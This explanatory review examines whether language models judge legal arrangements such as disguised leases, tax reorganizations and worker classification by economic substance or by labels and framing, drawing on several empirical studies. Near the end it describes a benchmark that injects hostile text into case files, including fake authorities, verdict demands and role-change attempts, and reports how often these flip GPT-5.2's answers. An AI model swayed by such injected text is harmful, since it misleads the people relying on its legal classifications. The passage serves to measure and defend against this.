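# Whether language models judge legal arrangements by their economic substance or by their labels and framing

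## What it means to decide by substance and not by form

Several areas of law require a court or an official to classify an arrangement by what it does economically, regardless of what the parties called it or how their lawyers structured it. Lawyers call this putting substance over form. People now bring the same classification questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether a model's answer depends on the economics of an arrangement or on the words used to describe it.

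A manufacturer hands over a machine worth $100,000 under a document titled "Lease". The customer must pay $2,000 a month for five years and cannot cancel. After the last payment, the customer may buy the machine for one dollar.

A US court will treat this as a sale on credit. The sixty payments total $120,000, which is what a borrower would repay on a five-year loan of $100,000 at about 7.4% a year. Someone who really rents out equipment gets it back at the end and bears the risk of what it will then be worth. Suppose this machine will run for ten years and still be worth $30,000 after five. Any sensible customer will pay the dollar to keep it, so the manufacturer will not get it back, and the customer gains or loses from any change in the price of used machines. The manufacturer holds a claim to fixed payments and a right to seize the machine if they stop. That right is a security interest,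 like the one a bank gets when it lends against a car.

The difference matters most when the customer goes bankrupt. A true lessor still owns the machine, but a seller on credit has only a security interest in it. If the seller never filed the public notice expected of secured creditors, a bankruptcy trustee can generally set that interest aside, leaving the seller as an unsecured creditor.

An arrangement's economic substance is the rights, risks, control and cash flows it actually produces. A label, such as the heading "Lease", doesn't change any of these.

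### The lease test in the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on commercial dealings that the US states enact as their own law. Its section 1-203 separates leases from security interests, and the New York State Senate's *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014) reproduces the version in force in New York. The section opens with a general principle, that the facts of each case decide, and then gives a firm rule for the clear cases. A transaction in the form of a lease creates a security interest if the lessee cannot terminate its obligation to pay during the term and any one of these also holds:

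- the original term is at least as long as the remaining economic life of the goods;
- the lessee must renew for the rest of that economic life, or must become the owner;
- the lessee may renew for the rest of that economic life for no extra payment or a nominal one;
- the lessee may become the owner for no extra payment or a nominal one.

ELFA, the trade association of the US equipment-leasing industry, calls this the "bright-line test" and says that the title "Lease Agreement" does not make a contract a lease. The machine above meets the test's last condition. In CALI's *True and Disguised Leases*, a lesson for law students, a music shop's $50-a-month "lease" of a clarinet is also a disguised sale.

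An option price is "nominal", in the technical sense used here, if it is lower than what the lessee could reasonably expect to spend on performing the agreement without exercising the option. If a customer who declines to buy a machine must dismantle it and ship it back, at a predictable cost of $4,000, then an option to buy it for $2,500 is nominal. Although $2,500 is not a token sum, a rational customer would always buy. An option to buy at fair market value on the day of purchase is not nominal.

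Section 1-203 also lists facts that do not create a security interest by themselves. A transaction can still be a lease even if the rent is worth as much as the machine or more, and even if the lessee bears the risk of loss and pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. These facts resemble ownership, so a reader who assumed that paying the full price makes a transaction a sale would misclassify many real leases. Deciding by substance therefore requires picking out the particular economic facts to which the law gives weight, and a general sense of economics is not enough to do that.

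The drafting has moved in this direction over time. Under an older version of the Code, quoted by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court in *In re Lerch* (1992), the test was whether the parties "intended" the lease as security, although a nominal purchase option settled the question even then. The current text drops the word "intended." If the lessee can terminate the lease mid-term, the firm rule does not apply and the court decides on the facts of the case. According to CALI, such a contract is likely to be a true lease.

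### Gregory v. Helvering and the economic substance doctrine

In the lease case, the label misdescribes the deal. Tax law has harder cases, in which every document is accurate and the legal steps really happened.

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had distributed the shares to her directly, she would have received a dividend and owed a much larger tax. Instead, she set up a new Delaware company, Averill Corporation, on September 18. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own stock to her. On September 24 Averill dissolved and distributed its only asset, the Monitor shares, to Gregory. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and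 reported the difference as a capital gain.

The statute then in force exempted stock that a shareholder received under a plan of "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of corporate assets to another company that the transferor or its stockholders then controlled. Gregory's steps matched every element of that definition. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her, but an appeals court reversed. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court sided with the government, and Justice Sutherland wrote that to rule otherwise would be "to exalt artifice above reality". The Court read "transfer" to mean a transfer made under a plan to reorganize a corporation's business, and Averill had never had a business and was never going to have one.

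Retellings of the case tend to blur how the Court treated Gregory's motive and her company, Averill. The Court repeated that a taxpayer may lawfully arrange her affairs to pay less tax, put motive aside, and looked at what had occurred. It also accepted that Averill was real, calling it a new and valid corporation. The transfers did take place, but all they and the company did was move some shares to Gregory indirectly.

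Courts built on *Gregory* what tax lawyers call the economic substance doctrine, a single tax rule that shares its name with the much wider idea of economic substance. Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* gives the statutory definition: it is the common-law doctrine that denies income tax benefits to a transaction without economic substance or without a business purpose. Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Preng, Webber and Vasquez, in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, quote the provision. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if both of these hold:

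- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its federal income tax effects;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those tax effects.

The second requirement is slightly at odds with *Gregory*, where the Court set motive aside. It also matters for testing a decision-maker, because a sentence about why the parties did the deal may decide the case under section 7701(o) but has no bearing on the bright-line lease test, which depends on terms, prices and economic life. Testers therefore cannot tell whether a detail is legally relevant without knowing which doctrine applies.

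### Worker status and economic reality

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, entitles employees to a minimum wage and overtime pay. It does not cover independent contractors, who are in business for themselves, as the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet 13* (2024) explains. The firm usually drafts the contract, and it saves money if its workers count as contractors, so it has a financial reason to label them that way.

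In *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947), the Supreme Court held that men who boned beef in a slaughterhouse were employees under the Fair Labor Standards Act, even though they worked under a contract, owned their tools and divided among themselves a fixed sum per hundredweight of boned beef. The Court considered the whole activity rather than isolated factors. Because the men's work followed the usual path of an employee, labeling them "independent contractors" did not take away the Act's protection.

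This inquiry is called the "economic reality" test. The test is whether the worker depends economically on the firm for work or is in business for himself or herself. On November 19, 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule that rewrites its version of the test, effective January 22, 2027. The National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) quotes the five listed factors, of which control and the opportunity for profit or loss are "core".

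| Factor | Points to independent contractor | Points to employee |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work (core) | The worker sets the schedule, picks projects, can work for competitors | The firm controls schedule or workload, or requires exclusivity |
| Opportunity for profit or loss (core) | Earnings depend on the worker's initiative or investment | The worker can earn more only by working longer or faster |
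| Skill | The work needs specialized skill that the firm does not provide | The work needs no special skill, or the firm provides the training |
| Permanence | The relationship is definite in length or sporadic | The relationship is indefinite or continuous |
| Integration | The work is separable from the firm's production process | The work is a component of that process |

If both core factors point the same way, the Department considers it "highly unlikely" that the other three will outweigh them. The Department also treats what the parties actually do as more relevant than what their contract would allow. For example, if a contract lets drivers refuse jobs but the firm drops every driver who does, the practice counts for more than the clause. Detailed instructions on how, when or where to work may show control even if the firm describes them as health, safety or quality measures.

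The rule is the latest in a long series of reversals. It rescinds the Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), which weighed six factors together, and largely restores a framework from January 2021. The Department stopped applying the 2024 rule in its enforcement in May 2025 and proposed the new rule in February 2026. These rules do not bind the courts. The National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* (2026) notes that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, and that state law can apply a different test.

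For some workers, the right answer depends on the date and the statute. The 2024 rule treated supervision by technological means as evidence of control. In one of the new rule's examples, a delivery platform monitors its couriers' location and deactivates accounts with too many cancellations, and the Department finds that neither practice indicates employment. A model that learned the 2024 text might well call such a courier an employee. That error would come from relying on an outdated rule rather than on a label, and a test has to name the governing rule to tell the two apart.

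### Label, legal structure and advocacy framing

Three quite different things can vary while the economic substance of an arrangement stays where it is.

The label is the name the parties give to the arrangement or to a person in it, such as "lease", "independent contractor" or "reorganization". Changing it can be as simple as replacing one word throughout a document.

Legal structure means the entities, instruments and steps the parties use to carry out the arrangement. Averill Corporation was an example. The four conditions in section 1-203 also describe alternative structures, since a seller who wants the machine to stay with the customer can write in a one-dollar purchase option, a duty to take title, or a free renewal for the rest of the machine's life. Label and structure together make up the form. Structure is much harder to see through than the label, because it consists of real legal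 acts whose combined effect a reader has to work out.

A user, client or lawyer engages in advocacy framing when they present the facts of a deal in a way that favours one side, without changing those facts. In Gregory's case, both sides had the same dates, companies and sums. Gregory's lawyers correctly told the Court that every element of the statutory definition was present. The government argued that the whole operation was without substance, and the Court agreed.

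The same decision-maker can handle one of the three well and another badly. Someone might easily ignore the word "Lease" but lose track of the substance in a chain of three companies. Someone else might handle both correctly until a user adds that he represents the manufacturer and badly needs a true lease. A finding about labels is therefore little evidence about the other two. However, courts sometimes hold parties to the form they chose, and in those cases a change of form may properly change the answer.

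### Staying put and moving

To judge by substance, a model must do two things, and it is easy to test only one of them. It must keep its verdict when an edit to the case has no legal weight (a should-not-change edit), and it must change its verdict when an edit alters a legally material fact so that a different verdict becomes correct (a should-change edit). The machine contract gives examples of both. In each row, the rest of the case is unchanged.

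| Edit to the machine contract | What varies | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The heading reads "Equipment Finance Agreement" | Label | Security interest |
| The customer must take title after the last payment, with no option | Legal structure | Security interest |
| The user says that he acts for the manufacturer and hopes for a true lease | Advocacy framing | Security interest |
| The option price is the fair market value on the day of purchase | Economic substance | Lease |
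| There is no option, and the machine goes back after five of its ten years | Economic substance | Lease |

The last two edits make the contract a lease, because the manufacturer now has a real stake in what the machine will be worth after five years. They also make it a poor bargain for the customer, who still pays $2,000 a month, but rent that covers the full price does not by itself create a security interest.

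Invariance is the share of should-not-change edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity is the share of should-change edits after which the verdict moves to the new correct answer. A model that answers "security interest" to every question about a lease has perfect invariance, because no label, structure or user pressure changes its answer, but it has zero sensitivity. It would get three of the five rows right without using anything in the contract. A model that changes its answer whenever anything in the text changes fails in the opposite way. If its verdict on the original contract is correct, it gets both should-change edits right and the other three wrong.

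A model can also be perfectly invariant and still wrong. If it calls the original contract a lease and keeps calling it a lease under every heading, it is as consistent as a model that understood the one-dollar option. Consistency therefore matters only if the model also classifies the original contract correctly.

The legal effect of an edit doesn't depend on how much text it changes. Raising the option price from $1 to either $2,500 or $30,000 replaces a single number. If returning the goods costs $4,000, the contract still creates a security interest at $2,500, because buying is cheaper than returning them. At $30,000 the customer has a real choice, and the contract is very likely a true lease. Rewriting the whole agreement in banking vocabulary might change hundreds of words without affecting its classification. A model that judged by how different the document looks would wrongly treat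 that rewrite as more significant than the change to $30,000.

### Judge models and three views of how they decide

Here, a judge model is a language model asked to decide a legal question, such as whether a contract is a lease, whether a driver is an employee, or whether a transaction has economic substance. (In machine learning, the phrase often means a model that grades the output of other models.) Its verdict can have effects even when the model has no formal role in a court. The owner of a small delivery firm may ask a chatbot whether her drivers are contractors and set their pay accordingly. A bank may run thousands of equipment contracts through a model to find those that need a public filing. An official or a judge's clerk may ask for a preliminary view before reading the file.

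The pressure on the verdict differs between these settings. In advice, the person describing the facts usually wants a particular answer, so the question itself contains advocacy framing. In compliance review there may be no advocate, but the parties to the contracts chose their labels and structures with the legal outcome in mind. Decision support for a court or an agency combines these pressures, often with a brief from each side. An error there also affects people who never chose to consult a model, such as the drivers whose overtime is at stake or the other creditors of a bankrupt customer.

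There are three competing views of how models reach such verdicts. The first is that models decide by the legally relevant facts, so their verdicts change when the economics change, but not when only the form or the description does. The second is that models react to wording that has no legal weight, so a heading, a synonym or the order of the clauses can change the outcome. The third is that models adopt the speaker's framing, so the verdict leans towards what the person presenting the case believes or wants.

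## The view that models decide by the legally relevant facts

On the first view, a model acting as a judge applies the law to the facts that matter legally and ignores everything else in the file. An experimenter can test this without access to the model's internals by independently changing one thing that matters legally and one that doesn't, then seeing which changes the verdict. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have run two such experiments, and in both the models followed the law more closely than federal judges did.

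### The war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran borrowed their first design from an experiment on real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They slightly modified a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and added invented briefs that focused on a single, easily understood legal issue.

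The experimenters varied two features of the file. Details with no legal bearing on the appeal made the defendant seem either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with a precedent. Each judge read only one of the four resulting versions, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the precedent from the effect of sympathy.

Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned what the defendant was like. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) later compared 31 federal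 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same task, and the students showed the reverse pattern.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model decided as the students had.

| Decision-maker | Effect of sympathy for the defendant | Effect of precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | Strong | None found |
| 91 US law students | None found | Strong |
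| GPT-4o | None found | Strong |

Posner and Saran then tried to change GPT-4o's behavior with prompts, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the language model Claude drafted from their paper and that they lightly edited. One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with such prompts in their first draft, and the October 2025 version reports none.

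The failed prompts support the first view more than the main result does. A model might ignore a defendant's good character because nothing in the question drew attention to it, but that explanation works less well when the verdict did not change after an explicit instruction to consider character. This result is also a concern, because a model that disregards one instruction about what to weigh may disregard others, including an instruction to consider economic substance.

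In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that models behave this way because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. The judges in the war-crimes experiment illustrate this gap between reasoning and motive. Anyone who learned judging from their written reasons would conclude that precedent matters and sympathy doesn't.

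Posner did not apply this to lease or tax cases, but it provides the best argument for expecting models to do well there. In those areas, courts' stated reasoning openly favors substance over form, as in *Gregory* and *Rutherford*. A model that learned that reasoning from the opinions should repeat it and decide accordingly.

Posner also warned that although models produce plausible legal arguments, it is unclear whether those arguments drive their decisions. If GPT-4o writes that a title is irrelevant, a tester still has to change the title and check the verdict. Spamann and Klöhn likewise had to compare verdicts to discover what the judges had left out of their opinions.

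The appeal is limited evidence even about precedent. Spamann and Klöhn described their precedent as weak, so it isn't obvious that a good judge would let it decide the case, and the experiment has no correct answer against which to grade GPT-4o. The experiment varied only the precedent and a fact without legal weight, so no legally material fact about the case changed. The human baseline is also small, with 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version. However, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) later tested 299 judges from seven countries and also found no effect of precedent.

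In the introduction to their first draft, Posner and Saran leave it to legal philosophy to decide whether GPT-4o is the better judge. They point out there that it resembled a group of students whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. The answer hardly affects the first view, which is that models track what the law makes relevant, whether or not good judging sometimes calls for more.

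### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, is more useful here because it compares rules with standards. A rule specifies in advance which fact decides the case, while a standard specifies what the decision-maker should care about and leaves the weighing to him or her. The bright-line lease test is close to a rule, but the economic reality test for workers and much of the law that puts substance over form are standards. A model could therefore apply rules very well and still fail at most questions of substance.

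The case again comes from an experiment on judges, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident with links to more than one state. In such a lawsuit, the court has to choose which state's law applies before it can decide what the injured person is owed. Klerman and Spamann's summary of the experiment, published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, names the two methods they compared. One is *lex loci delicti*, a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The other is the "most significant relationship" test, a standard under which the court looks for the state most closely connected to the dispute.

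If the accident happens in Kansas and the driver and the injured passenger both live in Nebraska, the rule selects Kansas law. The standard will usually select Nebraska law, at least on questions such as how much compensation one Nebraskan owes another. Klerman and Spamann varied where the accident happened and where both parties lived (Kansas or Nebraska), and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They also varied the court that heard the case (Wyoming or South Dakota), which determined whether the judge had to apply the rule or the standard.

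Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. This time they found no effect of sympathy. Judges given the standard tended to decide by the old rule anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann also report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the applicable law seemed to cap it.

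According to the University of Chicago Law School, AI models were completely consistent in applying the governing law in the same case and made no mistakes. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the model was GPT-5 and that it scored 100%.

The accident case is the best single result for the first view. Unlike the war-crimes appeal, it varies legally material facts, in this case where things happened and where people lived. The verdict changed to the correct new answer each time and stayed the same when only sympathy changed. In the terms used for the machine contract, that is full sensitivity and full invariance on the same set of cases. The rule and the standard can point to different states, so a model that had only memorized "apply the law of the place of the accident" would have failed wherever the standard applied. Many of the judges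 seem to have failed in this way.

GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a standard when the relevant considerations mostly point one way, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model applies one when they conflict. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done, though they concede that under a standard such a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion. This scoring requires a correct answer, and a standard provides one only when its considerations mostly agree. A court's choice between two states, one of which is home to both parties, may be such a case. The case of a courier who sets her own hours but can raise her earnings only by working longer is harder, because the two core factors of the Department of Labor's test point in opposite directions and have to be weighed.

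### Whether verdicts waver only in contested cases

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, has produced the best-known evidence against the view that models decide by the legally relevant facts. He put five legal questions to ChatGPT and reworded each of them 2,000 times without changing its meaning. A model that decides by the legally relevant facts should give the same answer every time, but ChatGPT did not. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found the models' judgments "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model" (quoted in Arbel and Hoffman, *Generative Gap Filling*, 2026). Output processing is how an experimenter turns what the model produces into a verdict.

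A defender of the first view can reply that the average doesn't show which questions a model wavers on. Suppose one model splits evenly between two answers on two of five questions and never wavers on the other three, while a second model gives its less common answer 20% of the time on every question. Both average 20% over the five questions, but the first is unreliable only where the law itself may be close to evenly balanced and human judges disagree too. The second is somewhat unreliable on every question, including those with a clear answer.

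Arbel and Hoffman's own experiments give this reply some indirect support. They took real contracts, hid an agreed clause, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options. On 119 recent commercial contracts, six models were right 87% of the time overall. All six were right on 87 of the contracts. Fifteen contracts produced about three-quarters of the mistakes, and all six models missed the same five. For another 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked in one session whether party A should win and in a separate session whether party B should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Some of the remaining 15% may only reflect how often a verdict changes when the same prompt is run again.

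Most of these figures measure wrong answers, but Choi's complaint was about answers that change with the wording, and a model can give the same wrong answer 2,000 times. To confirm the reply, researchers would have to show that changes in answers cluster in contested cases, and identify those cases without looking at the model. They could, for instance, compare appeals that split the judges with appeals that did not. If a case counts as contested because the model wavers on it, the claim that models waver only in contested cases is true by definition.

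Even a successful reply would defend the view only in part. Parties who want a tax benefit or a cheaper workforce have good reason to design arrangements that fall close to the legal line, and courts see many such cases. Wavering there would affect the disputes that doctrines of substance exist to resolve. But a disguised arrangement need not be a close case. The one-dollar lease is disguised, yet section 1-203 leaves no doubt about how to classify it. Even in this reduced version, the first view makes the clear and easily tested prediction that changing that contract's title will have no effect on the verdict.

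### Two senses of "formalist"

Posner said in his lecture that "the AI was a formalist," meaning that it followed the law and disregarded sympathy. He contrasts formalists with realists, who are also influenced by fairness and feeling. Tax and commercial lawyers often use "formalist" to mean someone who takes a transaction at face value and classifies it by its documents and legal steps. A model can be a formalist in Posner's sense without being one in the tax lawyer's sense.

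Sometimes the two even exclude each other. The bright-line lease test gives no weight to a contract's title, so a strict rule-follower will call the machine contract a security interest. Here, following the rule *is* looking past the label. In *Gregory*, a strict rule-follower would have stopped at the statutory definition and ruled for the taxpayer. The same habit of mind gets the lease right and the reorganization wrong. Knowing that GPT-4o is a rule-following formalist therefore doesn't tell anyone how it handles form until they know how the doctrine in question is written. (Experiments that set a rule's text against its purpose come closer to the *Gregory* problem.)

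Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments varied a deal's label, its legal structure, or its rights, risks and cash flows. Neither varied who was asking or what that person hoped to hear. The facts were also stated plainly. In the accident case, for example, no document misstated where the crash happened, and nobody had chosen the car's route to obtain a better law. GPT-5 had to decide which facts mattered, but it never had to look past a description chosen for its legal effect to work out what the facts were.

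A label is also harder to ignore than a sympathetic defendant, whose good character has no bearing on whether the trial court got the law right. The title "Lease" is evidence of what a document is, because most documents with that title presumably are leases. A reader who has seen only the title should therefore guess "lease", but should go by the terms after reading them. The first view is right only if models make this switch, and the finding that they ignore sympathy is no evidence that they can.

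Arbel and Hoffman's experiments offer some evidence for this view, although the models had to predict a hidden clause rather than classify a deal. In the main experiment, on three contracts, the models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practising lawyers. In one contract, between a musician and a talent agency, the question was whether the agency kept its commission after an injury forced the musician to cancel. Given only the contract's title, the models did barely better than chance (25%). Given the text, the leading models scored above 90%, so they must have inferred the answer from the surrounding terms.

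On the other two contracts, withholding the text did not reduce the models' accuracy, because they could rely on what such deals usually say. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from such general expectations and one-third from the particular wording. They also used a model to help rewrite the contracts, so that a pro-buyer agreement became pro-seller and the reverse, and accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. The predictions changed with the text, but not enough, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" on these contracts. Similarly, on the 119 recent contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, but 59.8% of the time when it departed from the default. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures are only suggestive.

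A disguised lease is a contract of the second kind, since its terms differ from what a reader would expect from its title. If the same expectations affect how models classify contracts, the title will bias them towards the wrong classification. The bias should be weaker than in Arbel and Hoffman's test, because the machine contract states the one-dollar option, whereas in their test the decisive clause was missing and the models had to infer it.

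## The view that models react to wording without legal weight

The second view is that wording or facts without legal weight can change a model's verdict. Choi's experiment supports this view, but he reworded legal questions rather than relabeling deals.

The view covers two faults. A model has a label effect if it calls the same contract a lease more often under the title "Lease" than under "Equipment Finance Agreement". A drafter who knows this can pick the title that makes the answer he wants more likely. A model is unstable if almost any change to the text alters some of its verdicts, in no particular direction. A drafter can't use instability to get a chosen answer, but a user who dislikes an answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives one he prefers.

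### No direct test of labels

A simple experiment would be to take contracts like the machine lease, change only the title, and run each version through a model many times. Searches covering leases, loans and equity, worker status, securities and tax transactions found no study that changed the label or the legal structure while keeping the economics fixed. The existing experiments make other edits, mostly in criminal and human-rights cases, so they bear on labels only by analogy.

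The closest work in subject matter is *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), which uses 36 tax-minimization strategies divided into 153 steps. In one strategy, a trust receives an asset and a US taxpayer gets the power to take a subtrust's property for himself, with the aim of giving him an $80 loss to report. The test replaces one step with another that should make the strategy fail, so it is a should-change edit.

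A model could catch every such swap and still misjudge an arrangement that has a new name or takes a longer route to the same result. A tester would check this by comparing two sets of steps that leave everyone in the same economic position. *Gregory* provides such a pair, since United could have transferred the Monitor shares directly or through Averill.

### Swapping facts about the defendant and the court

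The largest experiment on facts without legal weight concerns criminal sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, leaving the rest of the judgment alone. They varied 65 kinds of fact, with 161 values in total, which produced 177,100 versions.

Some of the facts describe people, such as their ethnicity, education, wealth or household registration. Others describe the procedure, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. Hu and colleagues removed cases in which a fact could matter legally. For instance, a defendant's occupation may be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

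They gave the cases to 16 models, including Chinese and American ones, and compared the prison sentences the models proposed. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. With the models' randomness set to zero, changing one fact altered the output in roughly 15% to 18% of judgments, averaged over 15 models.

That figure doesn't apply to verdicts such as "lease" or "security interest". A prison sentence that moves from 36 to 37 months counts as a change, but a small shift in a model's leaning would usually leave a two-way classification unchanged. Some of the changes are also noise, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at a randomness setting of zero, as Hu and colleagues point out.

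Their test for bias handles noise better. For each fact, they compared sentences across versions of the same judgment, so that differences between crimes would not affect the result, and estimated whether one value of the fact led to systematically longer sentences. They tested 96 values per model. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant by luck alone, so Hu and colleagues tested whether each model had more significant results than luck would explain. Fourteen of the 15 models did. The defendant's wealth, for example, shifted sentences in most models, while the victim's age did so in only one.

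So irrelevant facts did push sentences in particular directions. But models whose answers changed more often had fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them. A tester who only counts how often a verdict flips when the title changes could therefore miss a label effect in a fairly stable model, or suspect one in a model that is just erratic.

Two of the facts associated with the most bias were the level of the court and the compulsory measure, such as detention, imposed on the defendant before trial. Both carry information about the likely sentence. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so someone who knew only the court's level would be right to expect a longer sentence from one. The judgment already describes the crime, so the court's level should add little. But a model trained on thousands of judgments in which high courts and long sentences appear together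 may in effect count the seriousness of the crime twice.

A contract's title is a similar clue, and it should not affect the judgment once the reader has read the one-dollar option. If models can't disregard the level of a court after reading the facts, they may not disregard a title either. This is probably the best reason in the published evidence to expect a label effect.

It is still an argument by analogy, and sentencing differs from transaction law in ways that both weaken and strengthen it. A judge can choose among many lawful sentences, so a slight influence can change the result, while the bright-line lease test allows no such discretion. Models have also had a chance to learn from published opinions that a document's title does not determine its legal effect, whereas few criminal judgments are likely to contain a warning to disregard the level of the court. On the other hand, the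 parties to a disguised lease write its title with the legal result in mind, while the defendants in these cases didn't write the facts that Hu and colleagues swapped.

The models were also poor at the task, giving sentences that differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. A model this poor at sentencing may rely more on irrelevant clues. Newer and larger models in the sample were no less biased, but the sample ends in mid-2025.

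Models' verdicts can shift much more when the clue is more informative. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models approved or refused requests under a written policy after seeing earlier cases. Changing the recorded outcomes of those cases shifted decisions by about 54 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 31 for Luna and Haiku. The paper calls this a "label effect", but its labels are past decisions, not names for an arrangement.

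Models can legitimately give some weight to past decisions, because these show how somebody has applied the policy. More importantly for labels, the shift was small in cases that were not borderline, which gives some support to the reply that models waver mainly in contested cases. The shift was still 37.5 points in a test that let a model reason at length before answering.

### Typing errors and irrelevant scenery

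People who ask a chatbot about their own legal problem rarely write like lawyers. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models will serve these users, because an expert has already organized the facts in each test question and removed the irrelevant ones.

They illustrated this with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions, and three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini). In one test they inserted a typing error every two, three or four words by deleting a letter, swapping two letters or hitting a neighboring key. In another they put 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery on each side of the question, or put two such sentences between every sentence of the question and every answer option. The scenery contained no numbers, legal terms or instructions.

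Accuracy generally fell in both tests, and the ranking of the three models changed. For some models, though, more typing errors did not always mean more wrong answers. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions from such a small sample. With 100 questions, each answer counts for one percentage point, so a handful of changed answers can reorder three models with similar scores.

These results concern instability rather than bias toward one party, since neither a misspelled word nor a mountain view favors the lessor or the lessee. They also measure accuracy, which is related to invariance but can hide changes, because a model's score stays the same if one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. All three models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

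Lou and Shin say that people without lawyers typically leave out material facts, bury others in a long story, and use popular terms in place of legal ones. These habits are closer to the problem of substance and form than what Lou and Shin tested. A shop owner who writes "my lease on the oven" may have bought the oven on credit. In that case, nobody chose the word "lease" for its legal effect, and she may never mention the purchase option. Lou and Shin chose scenery as the mildest kind of distraction, and expect facts that are on topic but immaterial to do more damage.

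### Material facts changed and hostile text added

A model that never changed its answer would do well on every test described so far. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models change their answers when they should. The models had to list the articles of China's Criminal Law that apply to a set of facts.

This test uses 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, each about 135 Chinese characters long. The edited version of a case might change the amount stolen, the defendant's role, or whether he acted intentionally. In one bribery case, the edits add the defendant's surrender to the authorities, so an article on surrender also applies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for change alignment, a measure of how well its answers followed such edits. It gave exactly the right new list of articles 69% of the time.

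Their should-not-change edits include paraphrases, synonyms and reordered facts, which are close to what the second view is about. But the main results come from hostile text added to the file, which left the facts unaltered. It contained invented legal authorities, demands for a particular verdict, attempts to give the model a different role or imitations of an answer's format. GPT-5.2's list of articles stayed the same in only 6% of pairs, and the attacks turned 56% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

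| Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment after should-change edits | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Exactly the right list after should-change edits | 69% | 77% |
| Same list with and without hostile text | 6% | 26% |
| Correct answers lost to hostile text | 56% | 50% |
| Correct both with and without hostile text | 0.8% | 16% |

The scoring greatly exaggerates the contrast between GPT-5.2's fairly good results at following the facts and its poor results when someone added irrelevant text. In one of the paper's examples, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine, and the right answer is a list of four articles, covering drug trafficking, repeat offending, surrender and the confiscation of illegal gains. If a model gives all four and then drops the confiscation article after an edit, its list has changed, although it still finds him guilty of the same crime. The real cases used for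 the hostile-text test have four or five applicable articles on average, compared with fewer than two in the made-up cases used to test whether models follow the facts, so their lists can change in many more small ways.

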